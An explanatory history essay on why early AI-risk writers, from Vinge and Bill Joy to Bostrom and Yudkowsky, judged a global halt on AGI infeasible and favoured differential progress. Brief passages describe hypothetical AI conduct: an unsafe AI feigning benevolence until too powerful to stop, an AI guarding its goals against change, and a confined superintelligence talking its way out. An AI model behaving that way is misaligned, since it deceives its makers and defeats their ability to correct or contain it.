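# Why early AI risk thinkers judged a halt infeasible and chose differential progress, 2000–2015

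## The question, the people and the terms

Between 2000 and 2015 a small number of writers, most of them in the United States and Britain, developed the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could end humanity. AGI means software able to do the full range of human intellectual work, including research on AI itself. These writers acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build it. Few of them asked the world to stop trying. For most of this period they argued that a halt was infeasible, that attempting one could do harm, and that people who cared about the outcome should try to influence which technologies came first and who built the first AGI.

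This position is surprising for people who thought AGI might kill everyone, and later events have made it more so. The Singularity Institute, the research group at the centre of this history, is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop all AI development until someone works out how to make it safe. In 2010 its staff and associates thought otherwise. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismissed a restrictive global treaty in one sentence, arguing that the benefits of AI and the competitive advantages it would bring would make such a treaty difficult to enforce.

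### Intelligence explosion, existential risk, relinquishment, Friendly AI

The fear goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records that he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how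 to keep it under control", a condition that later quotations often drop. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

Good had sketched the idea six years earlier. In a 1959 passage reproduced in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good anticipated much of the later programme here, since he assumed the explosion would happen and treated the machines' aims as the part that people could choose.

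Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing pressures on the speed of such an explosion: each improvement makes AI systems better at finding further improvements, but the easiest improvements get used up first. They acknowledged that the speed was hard to estimate but expected it to be high, perhaps too high for researchers and policy-makers to develop safety measures during the explosion. On that assumption, the safety work has to be done beforehand.

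A very capable AI could endanger people without hating them, because human survival takes energy and other scarce resources that an AI with some unrelated goal could use for other things. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe system might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough to stop, since its makers would otherwise destroy it before it reached its goal. A wide range of designs could therefore look safe in the laboratory.

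An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if nobody died.

*Relinquishment* means that everyone deliberately gives up developing a technology, either permanently or for a long time. It goes further than regulation, which lets the work continue under rules. Muehlhauser traces the idea to the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged people to destroy every machine before machines came to rule them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the word into the AI debate when he called for relinquishment in an essay in 2000.

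The Singularity Institute's alternative was *Friendly AI*, with a capital F. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term to AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and that help people and do not harm them. The definition covered systems at that level of ability and every level above it. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that worked only because the machine had limited intelligence or false beliefs, since it would fail once the machine improved. By 2010 the institute had shortened its definition to AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable under self-improvement.

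Yudkowsky and colleagues used Gandhi to explain why an AI's goals should remain stable. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. A machine that can foresee the effects of rewriting itself should likewise refuse changes that would corrupt its present goals. It would protect bad goals as well as good ones, so its builders have to choose the right goals at the start. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought this was hard, because human values are complicated in ways that people cannot see through introspection.

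### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Many of the people in this history met on the internet mailing lists of transhumanism, a movement enthusiastic about using technology to radically improve human biology and extend life. The Extropians list opened in 1991, and according to Muehlhauser its members discussed many of the ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel later developed in public. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records the start of two more specialised lists, Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list in March 1999 and SL4, on superintelligent AI and its risks, in February 2000.

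The early AI risk thinkers were well disposed towards technology. Yudkowsky, an American born in 1979, recalled in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008) that at nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to the forecasters of famine and to those who wanted to regulate nuclear power "into oblivion". He wrote that he grew up with a clear idea of who the good guys and the bad guys were. The later case against a ban has to be judged on its reasons, but the people who made it were not neutral about bans to begin with.

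On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians list. The plan was to reach smarter-than-human intelligence through open-source AI development, which was meant to spark an AI industry. The target date was 2010 if work began soon. In July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins).

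Accounts of the institute's original purpose differ somewhat. MIRI writes in its own history that the original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised in 2000–2003 that there would be a problem in aligning such an AI with human values. But the mission in the institute's early tax forms, as quoted by Timelines, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and *Creating Friendly AI* came out less than eleven months after the founding. On both accounts, the founders meant to build smarter-than-human AI. As they grew more worried about the danger, they changed what kind of AI they wanted to build, but for a long time they still intended to build one. The 2007 mission statement still began with developing AGI, now "safe, stable and self-modifying", and the 2013 statement kept open the option of building a smarter-than-human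 intelligence "as necessary".

The institute was very small for such an aim. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed its staff. It had four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 to Yudkowsky's $80,000, and a handful of visiting fellows who received room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month (Karnofsky 2011). The staff put total expenses at about $500,000 a year. The investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 received over the previous year. These were rough figures; the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show revenue of $914,898 and expenses of $644,669 for 2010. Expenses had reached about $1.65 million by 2015. A prospective donor analysed the filings for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI* (2011) and found that Thiel and several other large donors supplied most of the money, and that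 the institute did not have the reserves to cover a year's spending.

The staff told Karnofsky that their mission was ultimately to ensure that someone built Friendly AI before anyone built the unfriendly kind, so they were wary of publishing or patenting anything that would help people build AGI in general. They were still laying the groundwork for Friendly AI, and thought a project to build it might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky accepted many of their premises but doubted that they had the right team or the right approach.

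A group paying four salaries could at least imagine raising a few million dollars for a team of programmers, but it could not negotiate or police a worldwide ban. This probably narrowed the options its members took seriously, though this is an inference. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the institute was too small to carry out all the needed research and could only get it started. When they argued against a treaty, they cited the difficulty of enforcing it and did not mention the institute's size.

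### Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

The other centre was at Oxford. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had joined the Extropians in the 1990s, was writing about existential risks by 2001, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the university. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, funded it through a gift to Oxford that year of more than £70 million. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes FHI's share as a small portion of the gift, enough to pay a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, also a Swede and an Extropian, was among the first researchers Bostrom hired.

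FHI was no larger than its American counterpart. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes took on less relevant topics for the funding. Much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. Members had discussed the risk from AI for years, but it became a main subject of research only around 2010 and 2011, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk and its chapter on AI grew too long. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). So for the first half of the period, Oxford's contribution to the question of a halt came mostly from Bostrom's general writing on dangerous technologies.

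The two groups knew each other well. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008 and wrote two chapters of the book on the subject that Bostrom co-edited.

### Vinge's claim of 1993

Both groups started from the ideas of Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity" because existing models of the future would stop working at that point, and many texts of the period use that name for the intelligence explosion.

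Vinge asked whether the Singularity could be avoided. He allowed that it might be impossible, perhaps because machines cannot think, or perhaps because single neurons compute so much that the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. But he thought that if it could happen, it would. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, which he considered so compelling that a law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected progress to continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

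Vinge was reasoning from incentives. He examined no prohibition that states had tried, and the one ban he mentioned comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He was not the first to reason this way. In 1966, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, a writer named Cade argued that a nation led by a superhuman machine would quickly dominate the world, and that this alone guaranteed that somebody would sooner or later try to build one.

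Vinge used competition again to argue that building strict rules into a superhuman machine would not keep it safe. Rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and people would choose the rivals. He thought confinement would fail too, because a mind running a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually talk its way out.

Vinge wrote that people still had a limited kind of influence, because they start the process and are free to set its initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and added that it might not be clear which push was the right one. He had hoped that enhancing human minds with computers would be safer than pure AI, but ended up unsure, because enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite and humans have an evolutionary history of deadly competition that a mind built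 from scratch might lack.

### The view as five claims

The writers of 2000–2015 kept Vinge's premise about competition and added to it. Taken together, their position comes to five claims:

1. Someone will build AGI. The rewards are so large that one person's or one country's refusal changes only who does it and when.
2. A ban needs everyone. A single capable group that carries on is enough to defeat it.
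3. A failed ban makes things worse. Cautious people obey it, and the field passes to people who are less careful or who work in secret.
4. Success would be worth a great deal. Yudkowsky and colleagues mentioned the end of diseases, protection from nuclear war, and richer lives, all of which a lasting ban would give up.
5. The useful course is therefore to influence the order in which technologies arrive and the choice of who builds the first AGI. Bostrom's name for the part about order was differential technological development.

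Whether a ban could work is a separate question from whether it would be desirable, and the writers did not all rely on the same claims. Vinge was confident that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but much less confident that it would be good for people. Yudkowsky in 2001 described both the possible gain and the possible loss as arbitrarily large. His verdict on policy appears as early as the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI*, where he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside "selective support".

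## Bill Joy's call for relinquishment and the transhumanist reply (2000–2005)

In April 2000 the technology magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix and helped design three microprocessor architectures. He insisted that he was no Luddite, but he asked the world to give up some kinds of research for good. Over the next few years, transhumanists answered him with several of the arguments that later writers would use against a halt to AGI.

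Joy dated his worry to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots and become nearly immortal. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction and had expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate by about 2010. Then he learned of progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, and concluded that this rate could continue for another thirty years. He thought that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

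### Self-replication and the case for giving up research

Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He singled them out because their products, such as engineered germs or robots, might copy themselves and get out of control, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The extreme case in nanotechnology was "gray goo", a mass of microscopic machines that reproduce fast enough to destroy the biosphere. Joy took this scenario from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) and thought a simple laboratory accident might set it off.

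Joy also worried about who would have access to the new technologies. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and governments did most of the work. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so that small groups or individuals could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. Companies were developing them for profit, which made it harder to separate dangerous work from ordinary business.

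Joy relied mostly on other people for his arguments about intelligent machines. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared future robots to the placental mammals that wiped out nearly all of South America's marsupials when the two continents joined. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Joy also quoted a passage he had found in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, about people who come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. These fears concern competition and dependence. Joy hardly discussed whether builders could give a superhuman machine good goals, the question that occupied the Singularity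 Institute.

Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Leaving Earth would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a shield against runaway nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy replied that it could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He thought that defences against engineered germs and robots would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. His case depends heavily on this brief argument, because relinquishment would be unnecessary if defences worked.

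Joy modeled his proposal on the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons, and on the treaties on biological and chemical weapons that followed in 1972 and 1993. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open their work to inspectors, so he suggested new protections for intellectual property in return. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even if they suffered badly for it. He accepted that people would resist the loss of privacy, and that the harder it was to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder verification would be.

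Joy never said exactly which research should be given up and which should be allowed. He wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge", yet he thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. For AI, he offered no test that an inspector could use to tell a forbidden program from a permitted one.

### Kurzweil, More and Hughes

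Kurzweil, whose book had started the argument, agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with him about how much to give up. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all modern technology, and Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted to renounce broad fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which meant forgoing only particular dangerous designs. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, that engineers should not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. He also endorsed a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a replicating machine cannot copy itself without instructions from a secure central server.

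Kurzweil gave several reasons why abandoning a whole field would fail. Nanotechnology was the result of miniaturisation across all of industry, pursued by many projects with different aims, so there was no single programme to close. Competition meant that giving up technical progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a country. A broad ban would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only ones with the expertise. In April 2003 he repeated these arguments to a US House of Representatives committee considering a bill on nanotechnology research. He added in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (Kurzweil, 2003) that nobody could relinquish nanotechnology without relinquishing essentially all technology, which would take a totalitarian state like the one in *Brave New World*.

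Kurzweil's points about terrorists and totalitarianism together imply that some people would evade a weak ban, and that a ban strict enough to stop them would require tyranny. He did not consider that a ban some people evade could still slow research. Underground researchers would have less money, fewer colleagues and worse equipment. That might matter little to someone copying a known germ, but it could greatly slow a project that still needed major discoveries, as AGI did in 2000. Kurzweil showed that a ban would be incomplete, but he did not show that it would fail to cause a worthwhile delay, which he needed to do to prove it useless.

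Kurzweil's optimism about defences has a similar gap. He was encouraged that antivirus software had kept the damage from computer viruses far below 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers. He conceded that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. But if one escaped replicator can destroy everything, a defence has to work every time, and Kurzweil thought a ban could never be that reliable. His examples of fine-grained relinquishment also concerned physical machines, and he named no AI design that programmers should give up.

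Kurzweil said that he and Joy agreed that technology should progress, and that any difference between them was over how finely to draw the limits. In October 2005 the two published a joint article in the *New York Times* condemning the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and calling for international agreements to limit such publications.

Max More, a philosopher who had co-founded the Extropy Institute, was much less conciliatory. Within weeks of Joy's essay, he wrote the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which argued that relinquishment was both unworkable and unethical. More argued that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies with large medical, material and military benefits, and that the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading even though they are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He put the chance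 of a successful global relinquishment at practically zero, and thought a partial one would disarm the responsible and leave power with people full of hatred. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they would have the best defences.

More did take runaway AI seriously. He said transhumanists had already discussed an "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI", and he wanted work on preventive measures against it. He also proposed that people absorb advances in computing into their own bodies and organisations as quickly as possible, so that humans and machines would never become opposed camps.

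James Hughes, a transhumanist who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, accepted far more of Joy's case, agreeing that the threats were real and called for dramatic action. But in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he argued that bans "cannot and will not be implemented" and that the world needed international regulation with inspectors and penalties, up to military force. He thought voluntary codes of ethics were useful only to gain time.

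Hughes examined the arms treaties that had encouraged Joy and found them much weaker than Joy had suggested. After the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union and several other signatories of the 1972 convention secretly expanded their programmes. The convention had no provision for inspections, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected a protocol that would have added them, partly to protect the secrets of biotechnology companies and of American biodefence research. (Hughes wrote that the United States withdrew from the convention, but it remained a party.) He saw a little more success in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets countries have nuclear power while it looks for weapons work. He concluded that states might accept rules that let them keep the benefits of a technology, but would not accept a prohibition.

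Hughes's own plan needed more intrusive inspection than states had ever accepted for nuclear power. He wrote that the idea of a facility was "completely irrelevant" for AI, and that regulators would have to watch for dangerous systems throughout the world's computer networks. He said a principal obstacle was that states and companies were unwilling to open their laboratories, and he conceded that his proposal might sound as quixotic as abolition. He did not show that regulation is any easier to police than a ban, though it requires giving up less.

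Other critics objected to top-down control. The futurist Jamais Cascio debated Joy in April 2000. In *Open the Future*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he recalled that Joy had called for a top-down international regime modelled on nuclear controls. Cascio thought it a tragic mistake to restrict powerful technologies to an elite, and pointed to the hidden weapons laboratories that treaties had failed to prevent. Yudkowsky answered Joy in 2001 with an argument specific to AI.

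### Whether a ban could work and whether it would be right

Critics of Joy often claimed in the same paragraph that a ban could not be carried out and that nobody should want one. These claims need different evidence. People who weigh the risk of extinction more heavily could reasonably reject the second claim, but their disagreement would hardly matter in practice if a ban were infeasible.

Max More most clearly separated the question of whether relinquishment was feasible from whether it was ethical. He argued that it was infeasible, citing the incentives of six billion people and the record of nuclear weapons. That record is mixed, since eight states had such weapons in 2000 and many others that could have built them had not. He also argued that relinquishment would leave billions of people to die of diseases that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could cure. He called ageing and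 death the "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time. He granted that a policy would be right if it drastically cut the risk of extinction and did little harm, but he did not think the harm from relinquishment would be small. He also wrote that relinquishment would not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and human progress above mere survival.

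In referring to *Brave New World*, Kurzweil conceded that a sufficiently repressive government might enforce a ban, but he objected to the repression. How much repression is acceptable depends on how likely catastrophe is without a ban, and the two sides disagreed about that likelihood more than their shared talk of danger suggests. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 per cent risk of human extinction. He also cited Kurzweil's view that humanity had a better than even chance of surviving, which Joy did not find reassuring.

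Hughes made the moral case with more attention to risk. He wrote that over several decades, giving up technology might be more dangerous than continuing, because technology might protect people from natural dangers such as new diseases and asteroids. A ban on work with pathogens would also stop vaccine research, and a comprehensive ban on nanotechnology or robotics would leave the countries that obeyed it unable to study defences against those that did not. These objections would hold even if every signatory complied, but they apply best to technologies that help in defence, and whether AGI would help depends on whether its makers can control it.

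John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of information technology, replied to Joy from outside transhumanism. They agreed that self-replication was a serious problem but questioned the picture of technology that Joy shared with his critics. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) argued that technological prophets ignore the society around a technology, which makes its future look unavoidable. On this view, institutions shape a technology as it develops, so neither Joy's catastrophe nor Kurzweil's inevitable progress follows from the engineering alone. This weakens the claim that somebody must build AGI, although it gives no way of stopping a particular competitor.

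### The hope of ending death and disease

Most of Joy's transhumanist critics expected the technologies he feared to end the worst things in human life. Kurzweil told Congress that nanotechnology and related technologies of the 2020s would offer a chance to overcome poverty, disease, pollution and ageing. He noted that life expectancy had been 37 years in 1800 and said there was a moral imperative to continue developing such technologies. Joy had noticed how much the argument depended on this hope. He wrote that nobody should pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction, and suggested that people might choose a different utopia.

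Yudkowsky expressed this hope most urgently. In "Staring into the Singularity", first written in 1996 when he was a teenager, he complained that 150,000 people died every day and presented the Singularity as the way to end death, hunger, torture and old age. He wrote that people's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than themselves, and that any further problems were not theirs to solve. Anyone who believes this will see delaying the Singularity as allowing avoidable deaths.

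By 2000 Yudkowsky was trying to organise a movement of Singularitarians, whom he defined as people who thought it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and who worked to bring it about. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) imagined the last years before the Singularity, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to start "a Transcendence". He expected the public reaction to be a madhouse. He later added a note to his *Plan to Singularity* calling much of the plan obsolete, because the new Singularity Institute did not intend to develop AI by open-source methods and might not need to start an AI industry at all.

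Yudkowsky has since described this period as a mistake. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, he writes that he spent several years as an "accelerationist", hoping to create AI as quickly as possible, until he recognised that making it share human aims would take separate work.

### Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

In "Astronomical Waste", published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003, Nick Bostrom worked out how many lives would be lost by delaying technological development, and how much extra danger would be worth accepting to avoid that loss. He counted the people who were dying and also those who could exist if an advanced civilisation spread into space.

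Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might build a computer around each star that performs 10⁴² operations a second. He took 10¹⁷ operations a second as a typical upper estimate for a human brain, so the supercluster could run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second in Bostrom's rounding. Even without simulated minds, he estimated that if each star supported 10¹⁰ biological people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose tens of trillions of potential lives.

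Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing quickly, even though these figures seem to favor the fastest possible development. Extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay would lose only the beginning of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculated that for a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

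The comparison takes a few lines of algebra. Let *T* be the number of years for which a civilisation could use the stars, and *p* the probability that humanity gets that far. If each year is equally valuable, the expected value of the future is proportional to *p* × *T*. Suppose that a delay of *d* years raises the probability by 0.01. The delay is worthwhile as long as

(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) > *p* × *T*,

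which means that *d* must be smaller than 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01). With *T* at one billion years and *p* at 99 per cent, the limit is 10 million years. With *p* at 50 per cent it is nearly 20 million. The number of lives per century does not appear in the formula, so anyone who doubts the figure of 10³⁸ can still accept the preference for safety over speed.

The result depends on humanity having a long future once it gets through the present danger. If every later century carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about 10,000 years, and a percentage point of safety now would justify a delay of a century or two. That is still much longer than any pause people were discussing, though far short of 10 million years.

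Bostrom's argument can support a temporary halt if it makes the eventual technology safer, but not a permanent one, because humanity would lose the same future by never developing the technology as by dying out. The argument also does not show whether a ban would reduce the risk. Someone who agreed with More that a partial ban would give power to reckless people could accept all of Bostrom's arithmetic and still oppose Joy.

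Bostrom noted that the answer changes if only the present generation counts, or if nobody loses anything by never being born. On either view, if nobody now alive will live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, extinction is bad mainly because it would cut perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives. He thought this would be an immense disaster, but comparable in scale with poverty and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important but wouldn't outrank everything else. If some people now alive might live enormously longer, speed matters to them as well as safety, because those who die waiting lose their chance.

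If 150,000 people die each day, about 55 million die each year, a little under 1 per cent of six billion. If the technology would give everyone alive on its arrival an enormously longer life, each year of delay would deprive nearly 1 per cent of the present population of that benefit. When success is already likely, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point preserves the benefit for about the same proportion. By this rough calculation, a one-point reduction in risk justifies about one year of delay, or about two if the chance of success is only 50 per cent. On this view, a delay of several decades would have to remove a very large risk to be justified.

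### Whether hope distorted the judgement of feasibility

A person who longs for a technology has a motive to believe that nobody can stop it. Hughes later made a more general version of this charge in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter in the 2008 book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He compared hopes and fears about technology with older religious expectations of the end of the world. He argued that both bring characteristic biases that lead people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks and to become fatalistic about reducing them.

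More's essay is the best evidence for the charge. He would have opposed relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, so he had little reason to look for a version that might work, and he did not look for one. Kurzweil also had a theoretical stake, because he believed that technology accelerates by a law of its own and used that law to predict both an end to ageing and the futility of a ban. If institutions could hold back a technology for decades, his forecasts of longer life would be in doubt too.

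Yudkowsky had at least thought about the danger of wishful thinking. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he wrote that a good philosophy contradicts its owner's wishes. His example was Vernor Vinge, who had wanted to write about interstellar empires but reasoned his way to a future that left no room for them. The rule is sensible, but stating it does not show that Yudkowsky followed it in 2000, when his conclusions about AI suited his wishes very well.

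A better defence is that people with different hopes reached the same judgement. Vinge doubted that the Singularity would be good for humanity and still thought it unstoppable. Joy wanted relinquishment but admitted that ideas "can't be put back in a box" once they are out. Hughes shared the hope of saving billions from ageing, but his doubts about bans led him to demand surveillance and international enforcement, which many technology enthusiasts of the time would have hated. The difficulty they described also doesn't depend on what anyone hopes for. The benefits of AI were large, many people could work on it, and inspectors could not easily detect that work.

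Hope for a transhumanist future did not always lead to a demand for speed. Bostrom valued that possible future as highly as anyone and concluded that safety should come first. Yudkowsky still hopes for it and now argues against hurrying towards it, even to save people who are dying of old age. Hope probably did more to make Joy's critics end their inquiry early than to decide what they concluded. They had good reasons to expect that a ban would be incomplete, but they made little effort to find out how much time an incomplete ban might gain.

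## The Singularity Institute's first policy argument (2001)

Unlike Joy's other transhumanist critics, Yudkowsky considered the effects of a delay, and he concluded that delaying AI would increase the danger. His argument fills chapter 6 of *Creating Friendly AI*, about a dozen pages near the end of a long work on how to design an AI's goals. He released a draft for comment on 18 April 2001 (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*), and the institute published version 1.0 on 15 June.

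### Comparing one risk with another

Yudkowsky opened the chapter by criticising people who try to stop change when they should be choosing between changes. He thought people who find every existential risk equally intolerable would make bad choices. They might reject a fixed 20 per cent risk of catastrophe in favour of a plan with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk. The overall risk of that plan is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent.

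Yudkowsky had already used this reasoning on a mailing list, where Eugene Leitl wrote that Joy was right about AI and asked people to "just hold the horses until we're ready". In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied with an example in which relinquishment had a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk and a 99 per cent chance of raising it from 20 to 60 per cent, because rogue factions would develop the technology in secret. He told Leitl to explain in equal detail why slowing down would reduce the risk.

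The numbers were illustrations, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. Let *q* be the chance that a ban succeeds and removes the risk, *r* the risk after a failed ban, and *s* the risk of going ahead without one. The ban is the safer choice when

(1 − *q*) × *r* < *s*.

With *r* at 60 per cent and *s* at 20, trying a ban is safer only if its chance of success is better than two-thirds. If a failed ban raised the risk only to 25 per cent, a chance just over one in five would be enough. If the time gained by a failed ban brought the risk below 20 per cent, trying would be safer whatever the chance of success. So Yudkowsky needed to show that a failed ban would make AI much more dangerous.

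### The five quantities

Yudkowsky's main reason was the growth of computing power. He wrote that a single chip in March 2001 performed about a billion operations a second, and that the figure doubled every couple of years. Nobody knew how much computing power AGI would need, but he expected that having more would make AGI easier to build. He pictured the intelligence needed to create AI as a line far above human ability, slowly descending towards a row of peaks that represented the best current projects. When the line touched the highest peak, that project would succeed.

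He listed five quantities that would decide how dangerous this was:

- The intelligence needed to create AI, which falls as computing power grows.
- The intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness. More computing power leaves this unchanged, because he saw Friendliness as a problem of design and understanding.
- The intelligence needed to apply such a theory.
- The intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary.
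- How much differences in researchers' intelligence affect progress, compared with differences in funding and luck.

Yudkowsky thought that in 2001, creating AI still took more genius than making it Friendly, so anyone who could create one could probably make it Friendly. He expected better computers to reverse this, allowing people to build an AI without understanding how to make it safe. If talent still gave a project the lead, humanity would be safer, "though not safe". If money mattered more, safety would depend on how widely AI researchers knew and accepted a theory of Friendliness.

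With a great surplus of computing power, programmers could breed an AI by directed evolution, repeatedly selecting the programs that performed best. Making an evolved AI Friendly would take more work than making a designed one Friendly, so a project that skipped the work would win. Yudkowsky thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in those conditions, but not a hundred. With still more power, such as a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, someone might create AI by accident. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough for it. Later writers made a related argument about hardware overhang, and Leitl had argued for the opposite policy based on the same growth in hardware.

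Yudkowsky concluded that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make Friendliness any easier. That is a good reason not to delay safety research, but it does not settle whether people should slow AGI while safety research continues. He called the difficulty of inventing a theory constant relative to computing power, which does not mean it stays constant over time. He expected to improve his own theory with time and experience, and a better theory would presumably be easier for others to apply. By his own account, then, a delay would help if the theory improved faster than computers made AGI easier to build, but he did not compare the two rates.

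### Why nobody could relinquish AI

Joy had written that "we" must give up the dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. A humanity united enough to renounce AI could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computing power would keep growing, and AI would come within reach of the countries that had refused to comply, then dissenting factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement". Eventually it might emerge without anyone intending it.

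He distinguished AI from technologies such as cloning, which opponents can defeat by keeping them rare, because a few secret and expensive clones would change society very little. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic", and relinquishing a catalytic technology means nobody develops it even once. Stopping the growth of computing power would have closed the gap, but he wanted anyone who proposed that to relinquish nuclear weapons worldwide first, as a test case, since they have few or no civilian uses. He judged relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility".

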